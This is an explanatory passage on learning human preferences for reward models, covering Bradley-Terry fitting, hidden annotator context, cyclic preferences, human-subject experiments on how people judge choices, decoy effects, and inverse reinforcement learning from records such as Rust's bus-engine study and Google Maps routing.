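Suppose 60 per cent of annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C, the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A, and nobody makes mistakes. A beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time, which gives it a Borda count of 0.6. B beats A 40 per cent of the time and always beats C, so its count is 0.7. The fit ranks B first, although most annotators prefer A to B. A would come first if the dataset didn't include C, or if A and B were each compared with C less than half as often as with each other. The fitted order of two responses can therefore depend on which others the developer sampled.

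Annotators can also gain by misreporting. If the 60 per cent say they prefer C to B, B's Borda count drops to 0.4 and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a less contrived case, in which a chatbot advises school students on college admissions. Most users have well-off parents and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training then makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need it.

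Single answers from anonymous annotators can't reveal such a split. A probability of 0.517 could come from the two camps in the first example or from people who are all nearly indifferent. More answers from each person would help. If everyone answered the same question twice, with fresh noise each time, the two camps would repeat their answer 71 per cent of the time and the indifferent people 50 per cent. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that binary comparisons are too limited when annotators differ in unobserved ways, and they advocate ternary preferences, which involve three options.

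Another approach, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, is to capture the reward model's uncertainty by training it to output a distribution of scores for each response instead of one number. On a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, the distributions showed where the two goals conflicted. Penalising responses with uncertain scores also made the reward model much less likely to give the higher score to a response that answers a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

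### Stating the context

A more direct remedy is to make the hidden context an input. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) point out that two annotators typically agree on only about 65 per cent of comparisons. They attribute much of the disagreement to missing information. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor. They first specify or infer the context, then predict the preference within it.

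In the example with two camps, a reward model that takes the user's camp as an input can learn a difference of 1 for one camp and −4 for the other. The developer can then serve each camp differently or combine the scores by an explicit rule, such as averaging, instead of accepting the Borda count by default.

Pitis and colleagues prove that the error in the combined score difference is at most the sum of two parts, one from mispredicting preferences within each context and one from misjudging how likely each context is. Suppose the developer has both camps' preferences exactly right but thinks the camps are equally large. The estimated mean difference is then −1.5 instead of −0.5, and the whole error of 1 comes from the second part. Adding detail to the context makes preferences easier to predict but the context harder to infer. If the context names the preferred response, predicting the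 preference is trivial, but inferring the context is as hard as writing that response.

The approach works only if reward models use the context. Researchers tested this with more than 20,000 examples generated by GPT-4 Turbo, arranged in pairs that have the same two responses but different contexts, which reverse the preference. A model that doesn't use the context can't score above chance on these pairs. Existing models did better with added context but sometimes failed to use it. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on such examples, did better than GPT-4 Turbo and the much larger Llama 3 70B. A user profile inferred from 16 to 32 earlier choices also worked well as context for new ones.

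### Cyclic preferences

Context can't remove every conflict, because one person in one situation may still have cyclic preferences. In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who judges a robot's behaviour by position, speed and stability, and prefers whichever option is better on two of the three. Suppose the options rank as follows, with 1 the best.

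| Option | Position | Speed | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 |

B beats A on speed and stability, C beats B on position and stability, and A beats C on position and speed. Three annotators who each cared about only one feature, a different one for each annotator, would produce the same cycle by majority vote, which is known as Condorcet's paradox.

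The Bradley-Terry model rules out cycles. Fang and colleagues explain that it also implies strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A's win rate against C must be at least the higher of those two rates.

A general pairwise model gives each pair its own probability and requires only that P(i over j) and P(j over i) sum to one. There may be no option that beats all the others, so researchers look for a mixture of options that no other choice beats more than half the time. This mixture is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each pick an option and the preferred option wins. Suppose A beats B 90 per cent of the time, B beats C 60 per cent and C beats A 60 per cent. If every pair is equally common, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks A first, because its large lead over B gives it the highest Borda count. But a policy that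 always picks A loses to C 60 per cent of the time. The equilibrium mixture is two thirds C, one sixth A and one sixth B.

Colaço Carr and colleagues extend this idea to decisions over an unlimited number of steps. They prove that, under standard conditions on the transitions, there is an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. As with ordinary rewards, it can be computed exactly in time polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. In one of their simulations of a walking robot, tall postures are preferred to fast movement, fast movement to stability, and stability to tall postures. The optimal policy spends a third of its time on each, a split that no reward for individual postures would single out.

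### Winning more often and earning more

Some developers train a policy to maximise its probability of winning comparisons instead of its reward. Colaço Carr and colleagues note in an appendix that this can lead to a different policy even if the Bradley-Terry model holds perfectly. For example, suppose a steady action always earns 0 and a gamble earns 1 with probability 0.7 and −4 with probability 0.3, the same numbers as for the two camps. The gamble's outcome beats the steady one with probability 0.517, so a policy that maximises wins always gambles. A policy that maximises reward would never gamble, because the gamble's average reward is −0.5.

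Maximizing expected reward and maximizing win rate lead to the same choice if a policy can freely choose one response to one prompt, because the response with the highest reward is also the most likely to beat any other. They can lead to different policies when outcomes are random or the policy has to trade performance in one state against another, because σ compresses large reward differences. A penalty for moving away from a reference model can also make the resulting policies differ.

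Colaço Carr and colleagues resolve the conflict by having the policy maximise an average margin instead of the winning probability. They propose fitting a margin M(i, j) such that i beats j with probability σ(M(i, j)). If the Bradley-Terry model holds, M(i, j) is the difference in reward. The gamble's average margin over the steady action is then 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so the policy correctly rejects it. The method also works if preferences are cyclic, because M doesn't have to be a difference between two scores.

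### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues defend Bradley-Terry reward models by arguing that developers often don't need the true reward. To pick the best of several responses, a developer needs only their order, which any increasing transformation of the reward preserves. Sun and colleagues call this property order consistency and show that other methods have it too. For example, a developer can train an ordinary classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones, ignoring how they were paired, and use its log-odds as the score. In more than 12,000 training runs with six language models, two datasets and various levels of annotation noise, they found these classifiers to be an effective alternative to Bradley-Terry models.

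In the earlier example with scores of 1, 0 and −1, a classifier with unlimited data scores each response by the log of its ratio of wins to losses, which gives 1.42, 0 and −1.42. These scores are in the right order, but the gaps between them are too large. The classifier is less reliable when some responses mostly meet strong opponents, because it counts their losses without adjusting for the strength of those opponents. A Bradley-Terry fit makes this adjustment, provided that comparisons or shared features connect the responses.

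Knowing only the order of the rewards is not enough when outcomes are uncertain, because a gamble can be worth taking under one reward function but not under another that ranks the outcomes identically, as in the earlier examples. The sizes of the gaps between rewards also matter when a policy is trained with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, because they determine how much probability the policy shifts from one response to another.

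## Experiments on how people choose and compare

What a developer learns from people's answers depends on what people compare and whether their choices follow the Luce rule. Researchers have studied both using simple video games, hypothetical purchases and bags of sweets.

### Partial return against regret

Knox and colleagues tested whether people score segments by partial return or by regret, using a game in which a delivery van drives around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep loses $50, and both end the episode. Each step costs $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. A cell may hold a coin, which adds $1, or a roadblock, which takes away $1. The researchers wanted bad driving to be easy to spot but the best route hard to find. Hiding the best route makes the test harder for the regret model, which assumes that people recognise optimal behaviour.

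The subjects were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They read the rules, which gave every reward in dollars, and learned the game by driving the van, first on practice maps and then on the map used for the comparisons. Each person then saw 40 to 50 pairs of segments, most of them three steps long, and could choose the left one, the right one, "same" or "can't tell". Of 143 people, the researchers excluded 58 who did badly on a comprehension test and 35 more who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. They also dropped the "can't tell" answers, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

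The researchers gave both models the true rewards and fitted only the scale of the scores, which is equivalent to fitting the temperature. They measured the average loss on held-out answers. The last column of the table converts each loss into the typical probability that the model gave to the actual answer.

| Model | Average loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 0.54 |
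| Regret | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Three free weights | 0.55 | 0.58 |

Regret predicts the answers better than partial return, but neither predicts them well. Part of the loss is unavoidable because the researchers counted "same" as half a vote for each segment, and any such answer has a loss of at least 0.69 under any model. Christiano and colleagues had assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time. Here, adding random answers to the models didn't reduce the loss, even at the best-fitting rate.

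The model in the last row gives separate weights to the value of the starting state, the partial return and the value of the final state. The best weights were in the ratio −0.53 to 1 to 0.94. Regret would require −1, 1 and 1, and bootstrapped return with correct values would require 0, 1 and 1. So people care about where a segment ends almost as much as about the rewards inside it. The weight on the starting state is about halfway between the two models' values, so the data aren't clear evidence for regret over bootstrapped return.

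The study covers one map with deterministic transitions. A good decision there always has a good result, so the study can't show whether people would still favour a good decision that turned out badly. The researchers also taught the subjects the rewards, including those for sheep and brick roads, and excluded people who seemed not to have learned them, so the subjects didn't need opinions of their own. The researchers needed known rewards to calculate the regret of a segment. But annotators usually judge behaviour by standards nobody has taught them, and they may judge it differently from these subjects.

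### Changing how people answer

Knox and colleagues expected that training and the wording of the question would influence people's answers. Several of the same researchers tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They tried to make people's answers fit a chosen model, rather than looking for the model that best fits people. All groups learned the game's rewards, so differences between their answers should reflect how they turned rewards into preferences.

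In the first experiment, the screen displayed the partial return or the regret of each segment, without any instruction to use it. Developers couldn't do this in practice, because they would need the reward they are trying to learn. In the second, the researchers taught people to calculate one of these two scores and let them practise on 18 pairs, giving feedback on the last 12. In the third, they changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

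The table shows the percentage of answers that agreed with the score the researchers were aiming for. The last two rows come from a version of the game with random outcomes.

| Intervention | Target score | People (treated/control) | Control group (%) | Treated group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the score | Partial return | 39/42 | 48.6 | 75.3 |
| Showing the score | Regret | 43/42 | 55.9 | 75.8 |
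| Training | Partial return | 10/10 | 53.7 | 75.5 |
| Training | Regret | 10/10 | 68.8 | 75.4 |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10/10 | 60.0 | 86.3 |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10/10 | 72.9 | 72.6 |
| New question | Partial return | 9/9 | 54.8 | 65.2 |
| New question | Regret | 9/9 | 69.9 | 68.7 |
| New question, random outcomes | Change in expected return | 10/10 | 67.8 | 69.4 |
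| New question, random outcomes | Regret | 10/10 | 65.9 | 61.2 |

Showing or teaching a score brought agreement to about 75 per cent for both targets. Unlike the control group, the trained groups were asked which path had the higher score of the kind they had just learned, so their results combine the effects of training and direct instruction. The comprehension test may also have affected the comparison, because it removed 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group trained on regret.

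Training on regret had no effect when people then moved to a new game, in which a spaceship with different rewards flies to Earth. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people out. The group trained on regret rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), against 1.2 for the group trained on partial return. They also rated their ability to work out the score lower, at 4.6 out of 7 against 6.0. Both differences were statistically significant, but 2.4 is still close to "very easy". The researchers also point out that the control group already agreed with regret on 72.9 per cent of answers, which left less room for training to raise agreement. This explanation fits the results at least as well as fatigue does, since the trained groups did about as well in the new game as in the first,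 and the gap closed mainly because the control group did better in the new one.

Rewording the question moved answers towards partial return by about ten percentage points but had no significant effect for regret. In the version with random outcomes, the van can enter a tunnel and come out of another one chosen at random. Regret measures whether entering was wise, while the change in expected return also depends on where the van came out. To encourage answers based on the change in expected return, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" By the loss measure, this question unintentionally made answers fit regret significantly better and had no significant effect on how well they fit the change in expected return.

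Even the significant results need some caution, because each group had only nine or ten people. The tests treated each person's roughly 50 answers as independent observations, although one person's answers probably resemble each other. A few unusual people could therefore produce a difference that looks much more certain than it is.

Better agreement usually led to better learned rewards, but rewards fitted to the answers of people trained on partial return often led to poor policies. Few of the pairs contained a segment that reached the destination early, so the fit couldn't determine the constant that partial return leaves open. When the researchers added 50 such pairs with computer-generated labels, the learned policies improved.

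### What the wording changes

The control groups' answers in these experiments matched regret more often than partial return every time the researchers measured both. But in the experiments on training and wording, both segments in a pair started from the same state. The value of that state cancels, so when outcomes aren't random, regret and bootstrapped return with correct values predict the same answers. The score the researchers taught as regret was the highest total the van could still reach, which is a bootstrapped return. These results support the view that people look ahead, but they can't show whether people also consider where a segment started.

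They also show that the same people with the same rewards can give different answers to different questions. A record that an annotator preferred one segment to another is therefore incomplete without the question they were asked. A partial-return model is more reasonable if the question was about immediate outcomes than if it was about good decisions. A developer can choose either the question or the model to suit the other. Fitting both kinds of answers together without recording which is which would mix two different scores.

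The wording only partly shifts the answers. Even among people asked about immediate outcomes, the change in the value of the van's position still visibly influenced the answers. People can also follow a rule without agreeing with it. When asked how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 to 7, people trained on partial return gave it 4.2 and people trained on regret gave it 6.3. Their answers fitted the two rules equally well, so a good fit doesn't show that the model matches people's own judgment.

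The researchers knew the rewards, so they could tell that a new question had changed how people used them. Outside the laboratory, a developer who doesn't know what annotators want can't rule out that a question about "better decision-making" also makes them care more about caution or effort. The paper also cites experiments in which people changed their decisions when they believed they were training an AI system.

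### Duplicates and decoys

All of these experiments used pairs, but the Luce rule also makes predictions about larger menus. In a 1960 review of Luce's book, the economist Gérard Debreu described a listener who picks a recording of a Debussy quartet over a recording of a Beethoven symphony three times in five. The listener picks Debussy just as often over a second recording of the symphony, with the same orchestra and a different conductor, and has no preference between the two symphony recordings. The strengths are 3, 2 and 2, so the Luce rule predicts the listener will pick Debussy from all three with probability 3/7, or 0.43. Someone who first decides which composer to hear would still pick Debussy with probability 0.6. The example of two buses that differ only in colour, described above, is a later version of this objection.

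Debreu's listener was imaginary, but psychologists have found related effects in real choices. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates one with a choice between trips to Paris and London, both with free coffee. Suppose 70 per cent of people choose Paris and 30 per cent London. A third option is then added, a trip to London without coffee. If 40 per cent now choose London with coffee, adding an option that hardly anyone should want has made a similar but better one more popular. This is called the attraction effect, and the added option is called a decoy. Researchers have found such effects in people's choices between gambles and between products, in their judgments of what they see, and in honeybees and jays.

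Giving similar options similar hidden shocks can account for the effect of duplicates but not that of decoys. A decoy makes an existing option more likely to be chosen, and adding an option cannot do this in any model with hidden shocks.

A third effect is called the compromise effect. Suppose a traveller can choose between a hotel at $200 with a rating of 9 and one at $120 with a rating of 7. Adding a hotel at $60 with a rating of 5 makes the $120 hotel the middle option, and people often become more likely to choose it over the $200 one. This also breaks the Luce rule, unless the new hotel changes how much the traveller values price and rating.

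### Why pairs cannot reveal these effects

Testing the independence of irrelevant alternatives requires comparing the odds between two options across different menus. A dataset of pairs doesn't allow this, because only one menu contains any given two options. For example, the pairwise probabilities for Debreu's listener (0.6, 0.6 and 0.5) fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, but no number of further pairwise choices would show whether the listener would pick Debussy from the full menu with probability 0.43 or 0.6.

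An experiment has to offer the same pair with and without a third option. In the travel example, one randomly chosen group would see Paris and London with coffee, and another would also see the decoy. The researcher would compare the odds of choosing Paris over London in the two groups, leaving out anyone who picked the decoy. If the true share choosing Paris is 70 per cent in one group and 60 per cent in the other, about 350 people in each group give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Offering both menus to the same people would also show whether individuals change their choices.

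Preference datasets can contain context effects even if they consist of pairs. When a developer splits an annotator's ranking of several responses into pairs, each pair comes from a judgment made with other responses in view. Developers could look for the effect if they recorded the full set of responses shown each time and some responses appeared in more than one set.

Choices between pairs can also depart from the model by forming cycles. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky offered people pairs of gambles from a series of five. The prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents, while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. Some people preferred the larger prize when the gambles were neighbours in the series, because the chances looked nearly the same. But the same people preferred the gamble that was more likely to win when choosing between the two ends of the series, where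 the difference in chances was obvious, so their preferences formed a cycle.

Tversky had selected eight of 18 students for the main experiment because an earlier session suggested they would behave this way, so his results show that such cycles occur but not how common they are. Later researchers also questioned how many of his subjects had stable cycles. Someone whose ranking of the gambles varies from day to day can produce a cycle in the overall counts without having cyclic preferences on any day.

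### A choice model with context effects

De Peuter and colleagues built a model for learning preferences that allows for context effects. It is based on a psychological theory in which people have stable values but perceive them imperfectly. A person gets a noisy impression of each option's overall value and also compares the options one feature at a time, judging, sometimes wrongly, only which is higher or whether they are about equal. The person then chooses the option with the highest expected value given these impressions and comparisons.

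This can produce an attraction effect without any change in what people want. London with coffee is at least as good as London without it in every respect, and seeing this gives people further evidence that the trip with coffee is a good one. No similar comparison supports Paris. The effect is therefore a sensible response to uncertainty.

The exact probabilities in this model take too long to calculate, so the researchers trained two neural networks to approximate them. They also made a combined version in which the weight of each feature can depend on the average features of the menu, an idea from an earlier model, the linear context logit. The next table gives the average loss on held-out choices.

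| Choice | Options | Guessing | Luce rule | Linear context logit | Noisy comparison | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 3 | 1.099 | 0.944 | 0.910 | 0.882 | 0.882 |
| Rental properties | 3 | 1.099 | 0.629 | 0.613 | 0.612 | 0.605 |
| Alternative-fuel cars | 6 | 1.792 | 1.593 | 1.563 | 1.573 | 1.591 |
| Most compact voting district | 2 | 0.693 | 0.638 | 0.614 | 0.627 | 0.610 |

The combined model was significantly better than the Luce rule and the linear context logit on every dataset except the cars, which had too few menus to train the networks well. The Luce rule achieved between two thirds and 95 per cent of the best model's improvement over guessing, depending on the dataset. This is a good result for such a simple rule, especially as earlier researchers had designed the hotel and property menus to provoke context effects. However, a model with only slightly higher average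 loss can still make large errors on particular menus, such as those with a decoy.

The voting districts need a different explanation, because people saw them in pairs and no third option could have influenced them. All the models used a score that was a weighted sum of features. Suppose that there is one feature x and its weight is w + a times the average of x in the pair. The difference in score is then

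(w + a(x_1 + x_2)/2)(x_1 − x_2) = (w x_1 + a x_1²/2) − (w x_2 + a x_2²/2).

This is an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with the curved score w x + a x²/2. The linear context logit could therefore fit the district data better at least partly because its score can curve, so the better fit is not evidence that context matters.

A model that predicts choices better also doesn't necessarily give a better estimate of what people value. In the study of voting districts, small groups had separately ranked six sets of districts by compactness. De Peuter and colleagues compared these rankings with those implied by each model, using a measure that is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The Luce rule scored 0.16. The noisy-comparison model scored −0.17 at first, and 0.62 after the researchers added strong assumptions, not derived from the choices, about the sources of noise. They had tuned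 these assumptions on one of the six rankings, which they also included in the final average.

The model may be most useful when data are scarce, because it doesn't have to learn the common context effects from scratch. De Peuter and colleagues used the property data to simulate interviewing each of 75 people, choosing the most informative of the recorded questions. After each of the 25 questions, both versions of their model predicted the person's other choices better than the Luce rule did. Applying the model to chatbots would require describing each response by a list of features. The model would still leave out the effort of reading and interpreting the responses, which the researchers name as the next thing to add.

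### How people interpret other people's choices

People also infer preferences from choices in daily life, and the Luce rule may describe how they do it. Suppose that every ordinary sweet is worth 1 to Alice, and an observer thinks that the sweet x is equally likely to be worth 1 or 5 to her. Alice takes a bag with only x and leaves a bag with four ordinary sweets. With τ = 1, she would do this with probability σ(1) = 0.731 if x is worth 5 and σ(−3) = 0.047 if it is worth 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is worth 5 rises from 0.5 to 0.94. If she had taken a bag with x and three ordinary sweets and left a bag with one ordinary sweet, the probability would have risen only to 0.51, because she would be very likely to make that choice whether x is worth 1 or 5.

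Jern, Lucas and Kemp, in *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning* (2011), tested whether people infer others' preferences by inverting a model of how they choose. They gave 43 students a set of 47 cards, each showing the bags of sweets available to a person and the bag that person took. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked sweet x. The researchers ranked the same choices with a Luce model inverted by Bayes' rule, without fitting it to the students' answers.

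The model's ranks differed from the students' average ranks by 2.3 places on average. Two simpler rules did worse, with an average error of 7.0 for ranking choices by how surprising they were and 17.8 for ranking them by how likely they would be if the person liked x best. The second rule fails, for example, on cards with only one bag. Someone who loves x is certain to take the bag, but so is everyone else, so the choice isn't evidence of a preference for x.

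The model erred most clearly on cards where every bag contained x. Choosing among these bags gives no information about x, so the model ranked these cards equal to cards showing a single bag. The students treated the two groups somewhat differently, although they correctly put both below all the other cards.

The experiment shows that observers take the rejected options into account much as the Luce rule requires. It tests how observers interpret choices, so it doesn't show that the people choosing follow the rule. A follow-up, *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017), repeated a 1974 experiment in which people saw two choices and judged which was better evidence of a preference. The model again predicted the judgments, including one that earlier theories couldn't explain. A further experiment found that observers didn't expect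 others to choose the best option every time.

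## Inferring rewards from records of real decisions

The people in these experiments knew that researchers would study their answers, and most of them had little at stake. People also decide, for their own reasons, things like when to repair a machine or which road to take, and many of these decisions leave records. An analyst can treat these records as comparisons, even though no researcher asked for them.

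### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

Each month, Zurcher chose between two options for each bus, keeping its engine or replacing it, and the context for the choice was the mileage since the last replacement. Rust had records for 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985. He fitted his model to the 104 most recently bought, which gave him 8,156 monthly decisions, 60 of which were replacements. Across the whole fleet, mileage at replacement ranged from about 82,000 to 387,000, so Zurcher can't have been following a fixed mileage limit.

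Rust divided mileage into 90 bins of 5,000 miles. Keeping an engine in bin x costs c(x) that month, which covers maintenance and Zurcher's own estimate of the goodwill lost when a bus breaks down. Replacing the engine costs RC and returns the mileage to zero. Rust set c(0) to zero, because the choices can reveal only how running costs change with mileage. At temperature 1, the log-odds of replacing are

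c(x) − RC + γ(E[V after replacing] − E[V after keeping]).

The hidden shocks represent whatever else Zurcher knew that month, such as a failed component, a driver's report that the bus was running well, or a full workshop.

The estimate of RC for the newer buses was 11.73, assuming that running costs rise linearly and γ = 0.9999 per month. Zurcher had also told Rust that replacing one of these engines cost $9,499 on average, so the temperature is $9,499/11.73, or $810. Rust could use this to convert the other estimates to dollars. He calculated that monthly running costs rose by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles, although the coefficients in his tables give $3.91. For the older buses, from 1975, the figure was $1.70.

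Replacing an engine cost about 25 per cent more on the newer buses, yet Zurcher did it 57,600 miles sooner on average. According to the model's estimates, he did so because their running costs rose more than twice as fast. But Rust had no data on maintenance costs or breakdowns, so he inferred the faster rise from the same choices it is meant to explain. The records would look similar if Zurcher had simply been more careful with the newer buses.

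Rust also tested the assumption that the shocks are independent from month to month. If it holds, last month's decision should not help predict this month's once mileage is known. He found strong evidence against the assumption for the newer buses (p = 0.004) but not for the older ones (p = 0.15). He suggested that lasting differences between buses might be responsible.

### What the record could not settle about discounting

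Rust compared this model with a myopic one, in which γ is 0 and Zurcher considers only the current month. With straight-line costs, the far-sighted model fitted better. The p-value, the probability of seeing so large an advantage if Zurcher was myopic, was 0.029 for the newer buses and 0.053 for the older ones. Ferrall (2021), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, reprocessed the raw data for the older buses and found that about ten of the 4,292 monthly mileage changes belonged in a different category. The p-value for these buses rose to 0.078, so Ferrall concluded that Rust's "clear" rejection of myopia had weaker support. The paper's replication archive covers all six of Rust's main tests and describes their p-values as essentially unchanged.

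The assumption about costs matters more than these corrections. The next table gives the log-likelihood of Zurcher's choices for all 104 buses under several forms of the cost function. Values closer to zero indicate a better fit.

| Running costs | γ = 0.9999 | γ = 0 | Advantage of foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −300.3 | −306.6 | 6.4 |
| Square root | −299.3 | −302.7 | 3.4 |
| Quadratic | −297.9 | −299.3 | 1.4 |
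| Cubic | −296.5 | −296.4 | −0.1 |
| Any function of mileage | −261.6 | −261.6 | 0 |

The model with foresight loses its advantage as the cost function becomes more flexible. If every mileage bin can have its own cost, a model with any discount factor can reproduce any pattern of replacements. The choices are therefore evidence of foresight only if we assume that costs follow a simple curve.

Rust had a better reason to reject myopia. A myopic manager replaces an engine only when the current month's savings justify the whole price, so the myopic model fits the record for the newer buses only if monthly running costs rise by about $126 for every 5,000 miles. A bus with 300,000 miles on its engine would then cost about $7,500 a month more to run than one with a new engine, compared with $225 more in the far-sighted model. Rust considered this implausible, but he based this judgment on knowledge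 about buses, not on Zurcher's choices.

Even with linear costs, Rust couldn't tell how far-sighted Zurcher was, because monthly discount factors of 0.98 and 0.999999 fitted almost equally well. A dollar due in a year is worth 78 cents today at 0.98, compared with almost a full dollar at 0.999999. A lower discount factor makes Zurcher postpone replacements, and so does a higher replacement cost, so a lower discount factor combined with a lower replacement cost can fit the same choices about as well.

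The myopic and far-sighted models predict that Zurcher would replace the same number of engines at the actual price, but the myopic model predicts a much stronger response if the price changes. Engine prices had hardly varied in the past, so there was no way to tell from the record which prediction was right.

### Solving the model inside the fit

Rust's estimation method, the nested fixed-point algorithm, places one calculation inside another:

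1. Estimate from the odometer readings how likely a bus is to move up by zero, one or two bins in a month. For the newer buses the probabilities were 0.301, 0.688 and 0.011.
2. Guess RC and the slope of the running costs.
3. Solve the soft Bellman equation for this guess, which means finding 90 values of V that are consistent with one another.
4. Calculate the probability of each recorded decision, and add up the logarithms.
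5. Change the guess to raise this total, and return to step 3.

The method makes full use of the data if the model is right, but it must solve the whole decision problem again for every guess at the rewards. On Rust's IBM personal computer, computing the 90 values took about a minute, and one complete evaluation with 16,000 monthly observations took four minutes.

Rawat and Rust note that each step of the usual solution method takes time proportional to the cube of the number of states. If Rust had added a second variable with 90 levels, such as the age of the bus, his model would have had 8,100 states instead of 90, and each step could have needed 729,000 times as much arithmetic. Rawat and Rust also cite a 2026 method by Oğuz and Bray that avoids the inner solution and runs up to about a thousand times faster.

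The method's other weak point is that the analyst must specify how the state changes and what form the reward takes. Errors in either affect the estimates, and the model may fit the data well despite them.

### Starting from the choice probabilities

Hotz and Miller's method avoids solving the decision problem by reading values from the choices themselves. The bus problem is a convenient case because a replacement has the same result at any mileage, namely a cost of RC and a new engine. Its soft value Q is therefore the same in every state. Since log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), any difference in V between two mileages must come from the probability of replacement:

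V(x) − V(x′) = log π(replace|x′) − log π(replace|x).

Suppose Zurcher replaces 0.5 per cent of engines each month at 100,000 miles and 2 per cent at 200,000. The higher-mileage state is then worth less by log 4, or 1.39 units, which is about $1,120 at $810 per unit. Once the analyst has estimated these probabilities at every mileage, they can calculate the whole future part of the log-odds for a given discount factor. A single logistic regression can then estimate the remaining unknowns, RC and the running costs.

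The first step is the weak one. In the groups that Rust fitted, Zurcher never replaced an engine below 121,300 miles, so the observed replacement frequency there is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. The analyst has to smooth the frequencies, for instance by assuming that the probability of replacement rises gradually with mileage, and the inferred values depend on the smoothing. Even where replacements occur, estimating a probability of 0.2 per cent as 0.4 per cent changes the inferred value by 0.69, or about $560.

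Most decision problems have no action that resets everything. For these problems, Kang explains, the analyst typically uses estimated transition probabilities to simulate long futures in which the agent always takes the anchor action. This takes less computing than the nested method, but errors in the transition probabilities accumulate along the simulated path, and these probabilities are very hard to estimate well when the state has many variables. Rawat and Rust describe a refinement from 2002 that uses the fitted model to recalculate the choice probabilities and then repeats the regression. If this process converges, it gives the same estimates as the nested method fitted to the choices alone.

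### One classification and repeated regressions

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* also starts from the choice probabilities, but uses standard machine-learning tools for each step and doesn't need an explicit model of the transitions. A classifier first learns to predict the action from the state, which gives log π(a|s). The analyst also states what is known about the reward, such as the reward of an anchor action in each state. A series of regressions then estimates a value Q̂ for each state and action. The regression target for each recorded step is

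log π(a|s) − (anchor's reward in s) + γ × (Q̂ of the anchor in the next state),

with Q̂ taken from the previous round. After the last round, the reward of an action is the anchor's known reward plus the difference between the action's Q̂ and the anchor's.

In the two-state example, the log-probabilities are −0.281 for left, −1.408 for right, −0.127 for up and −2.127 for down. Right is the anchor in A, with a reward of 1, and down is the anchor in B, with a reward of 0. Nothing follows the choice in B, so Q̂ there equals the log-probability. It is 2 higher for up than for down, so the estimated reward for up is 2, which is correct. In A, Q̂ is −0.281 − 1 − 2.127 = −3.408 for left and −1.408 − 1 = −2.408 for right. It is 1 lower for left than for right, whose reward is 1, so the estimated reward for left is 0, which is also correct.

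Regression can share information between similar states and actions, which helps when people seldom choose the anchor. In a simulation with 40 actions, the mean squared error in the reward stayed below 0.5, compared with more than 4 for DeepPQR, an earlier method that learned its values only from anchor choices. In another simulation, with 20 actions, adding a separate dataset of outcomes from 5,000 trajectories reduced the error from 0.44 to 0.21.

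Like Hotz and Miller's method, this one needs a known discount factor and is unstable when there is an action people almost never take. Its guaranteed convergence is also slow when the discount factor γ is close to 1. With each regression, the bound on the error left by the initial guess shrinks to γ times its previous value, so halving the bound takes 34 regressions at γ = 0.98 but nearly 7,000 at Rust's 0.9999. All the published tests use simulated choosers, so they show that the method can recover a reward when its assumptions hold, but not how often those assumptions hold for people.

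### Routes in Google Maps

Zurcher's problem had one state variable and a few thousand decisions. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), Barnes, Abueg and colleagues worked with a road network of about 200 million states. Each state is a road segment, each action is a turn, and the trip ends at the destination. They trained on 110 million trips, and their largest model had 360 million parameters.

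Solving for soft values across such a network is slow, so the researchers assumed that travellers choose by softmax for a fixed number of steps and then follow the best route to the destination. Ten steps gave the highest accuracy, and training was 70 per cent faster than with soft values throughout. Accuracy in nine test cities was 50.3 per cent with ten steps, 50.1 with soft values throughout and 49.9 with softmax for one step only. These differences are small, so they are weak evidence about how people plan.

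The study reports a 16 to 24 per cent improvement in route quality, measured by how often the model's best route exactly matched the traveller's. The baseline was a rule that added hand-set penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads to the travel time. For driving worldwide, the share of exact matches rose from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent, a relative gain of about 16 per cent. For two-wheelers in the test cities, it rose from 44.8 to 55.6 per cent, a relative gain of about 24 per cent. A measure of route overlap, which gives credit for near misses, rose less for driving worldwide, from 0.69 to 0.72.

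A breakdown by type of reward shows where the gain came from. These figures are for driving in the nine cities.

| Reward | Exact matches (%) |
|---|---|
| Travel time and hand-set penalties | 42.7 |
| Weighted sum of road features | 45.5 |
| Neural network using road features | 46.3 |
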